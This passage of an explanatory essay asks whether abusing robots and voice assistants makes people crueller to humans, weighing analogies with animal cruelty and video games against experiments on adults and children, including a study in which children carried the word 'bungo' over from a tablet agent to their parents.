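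### Does abusing machines make people crueller?

Many people worry less about the robot than about what the abuse does to the abuser. Yang and colleagues quote one viewer who thought that anyone who chose to mistreat a robot would probably be inclined to mistreat humans too. Another viewer they quote warned that people who mistreat a humanoid may eventually do the same to an animal or a person.

The first viewer's claim is about what sort of person abuses robots, and the Twitter study is relevant to it. The second viewer's claim is about spillover, the idea that abusing robots changes how someone treats humans. A correlation can't establish spillover, because a person who was already cruel will tend to be cruel to both robots and humans. The difference matters in practice because if robot abuse is only a symptom of existing cruelty, preventing it protects only robots.

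The argument for spillover resembles Immanuel Kant's view of animals, as BBC Science Focus points out. Kant thought people should not be cruel to animals because it would harden them toward other humans, not because they owed it to the animals. Applied to robots, the argument is that people respond socially to lifelike machines, so hurting one means suppressing some sympathy or practising contempt. Doing so supposedly becomes easier with practice, and the habit carries over to humans. There is good evidence for the social response, but much less for the carryover to humans.

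Strait and colleagues suggest a narrower form of spillover, in which a man who sexualises a female robot strengthens his own stereotypes and becomes more biased against women. Lima and Morisseau doubt that this happens when he is alone with the machine, since a private exchange with a program does not obviously create a social norm. They are more concerned about exchanges that other people can hear. Sexist jokes can make prejudice seem acceptable to people who are already inclined towards it, and a joke aimed at Alexa in a shared kitchen might have the same effect.

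### Animals and video games

Cruelty to animals is the obvious comparison, because people who hurt animals are more likely than others to be violent toward humans. But a shared trait may explain both kinds of violence. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, found that people with sadistic personalities volunteered to kill bugs more often than others did. If the same people also bullied their colleagues, it would be wrong to blame the bullying on killing insects, because their sadism came first.

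The comparison with cruelty to animals is weaker still because someone who kicks a delivery robot may believe that it feels nothing, while someone who kicks a dog has to ignore its pain or enjoy it. Only people who think they are hurting the robot are doing something much like cruelty to a dog. Half the children who attacked Robovie said that it found their behaviour stressful or painful, so those children are a more worrying case than an adult who dents a robot he believes feels nothing.

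There is slight evidence that kindness to animals carries over to robots. *The AI Double Standard* cites a finding by Chernyak and Gary that children with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. Living with a dog may have made them kinder to the robot, but gentle families may also be more likely to get a dog. Even if kindness does carry over from dogs to robots, that would not show that how people treat robots affects how they treat other people.

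Sceptics prefer a comparison with video games. Millions of people shoot and run over simulated humans without doing it outside the game, and BBC Science Focus uses *Grand Theft Auto* as an example of how well people separate games from real life. Lima and Morisseau say that researchers have largely reassessed fears about games, and that other factors predict violence far better. They see little evidence that people repeat their abuse of assistants in real life. But they also cite reviews that link violent games to aggressive thoughts and behaviour, so the research on games is disputed.

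Robots on the street differ from game characters because they have bodies, and people react more strongly to something that moves in front of them than to a character on a screen. Shooting somebody in a game also follows rules that every player accepts, whereas a man who throws a delivery robot into a bush damages someone's property and may frighten a passer-by. He may also learn that he can get away with it, a lesson he would apply more readily to other property, such as bus shelters, than to people.

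BBC Science Focus also raises the possibility that beating up a robot could be a healthy outlet, leaving people with less anger for humans. If so, preventing robot abuse might do harm. The column offers no evidence for this, and most experiments on venting anger have not found that it calms people.

### Evidence beyond correlation

Randomised experiments have shown that contact with AI can change how people treat humans, though none of them involved abuse. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered studies with 1,261 people for *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*. Participants worked on a creative task with an AI or with someone they believed was human, then rated the work of another supposed human. Those who had worked with the AI gave harsher ratings, even when they thought the other person would never see them, so they weren't just being less tactful.

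The participants had also been more demanding and less warm toward the AI, which fits the idea that a brusque manner lingers. But the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis and did not assign anyone to be brusque. Rating creative work strictly is also much milder than cruelty.

Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill propose that when a machine seems to have emotions, people see it as more like a human and think slightly less of humans as a result. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, describes their five main experiments. In one, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind and were then more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing hot meals with shakes.

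A later experiment with 651 people compared descriptions of an AI therapist that could respond to emotions, an AI that made medical diagnoses and a simple survey program. Only the therapist led people to see humans as less human. In the last experiment, 331 people read about a customer service assistant and received a 25-cent bonus. Those who read that the assistant was emotionally skilled were less likely to donate the bonus to support the mental health of the company's human staff.

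The effect reversed when the researchers described a robot as having superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision. People who saw that robot dance rated humans as more human, apparently because the robot was too different from humans to invite comparison.

The London School of Economics, where Kim works, published an account titled *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*. That title is strong for experiments whose outcomes were opinions, a choice of gift card and 25 cents. The experiments tested the effect of seeing a capable machine, and nobody in them mistreated one. Still, they suggest a drawback to the popular remedy of giving robots convincing emotions, which might persuade some people to stop kicking robots but make others slightly less considerate of people such as waiters.

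Spillover seems most likely in children, who are still learning how to speak to people. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested for it with 22 children aged five to ten. An animated agent on a tablet sometimes spoke very slowly, and it taught the children to say "bungo" to speed it up. The researchers then had other speakers slow down too, to see how the children would respond.

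Seventeen of the children (77%) said "bungo" to a second agent, and 15 (68%) said it to a parent. Twelve (55%) went on using it at home. Only four (18%) said it to a researcher they had not met. Most said it warmly to their parents, as a kind of private joke, which they had not done with the agent.

The children could hardly have picked up "bungo" anywhere else, so this is clear evidence that a habit learned from a machine can carry over to conversations with people, and that children choose where to use it. Rudeness might spread less than "bungo" because children already know that adults dislike it. Or it might spread to the people they feel safest with, in which case parents would hear rudeness that teachers don't. The study consisted of less than an hour in the laboratory and one exercise at home, so it can't show how long such habits last.

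Burton and Gaskin studied only young adults and expected a stronger effect in children. According to *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), a statement from their university, BYU, Burton also believed they would have found a much stronger effect with Vector, a palm-sized robot with expressive eyes. This prediction would be easy enough to test.

Lima and Morisseau call for controlled experiments combined with studies that follow the same people over time. Researchers could start with the politeness features that Amazon and Google have added for children. A company could offer the feature to a random half of the families who wanted it, and some months later researchers could ask teachers how the children spoke to others, without telling the teachers which families had it. This would test whether practising courtesy on a machine makes children more courteous. The effect of practising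 cruelty would remain untested, and ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers assign children at random to abuse a robot.
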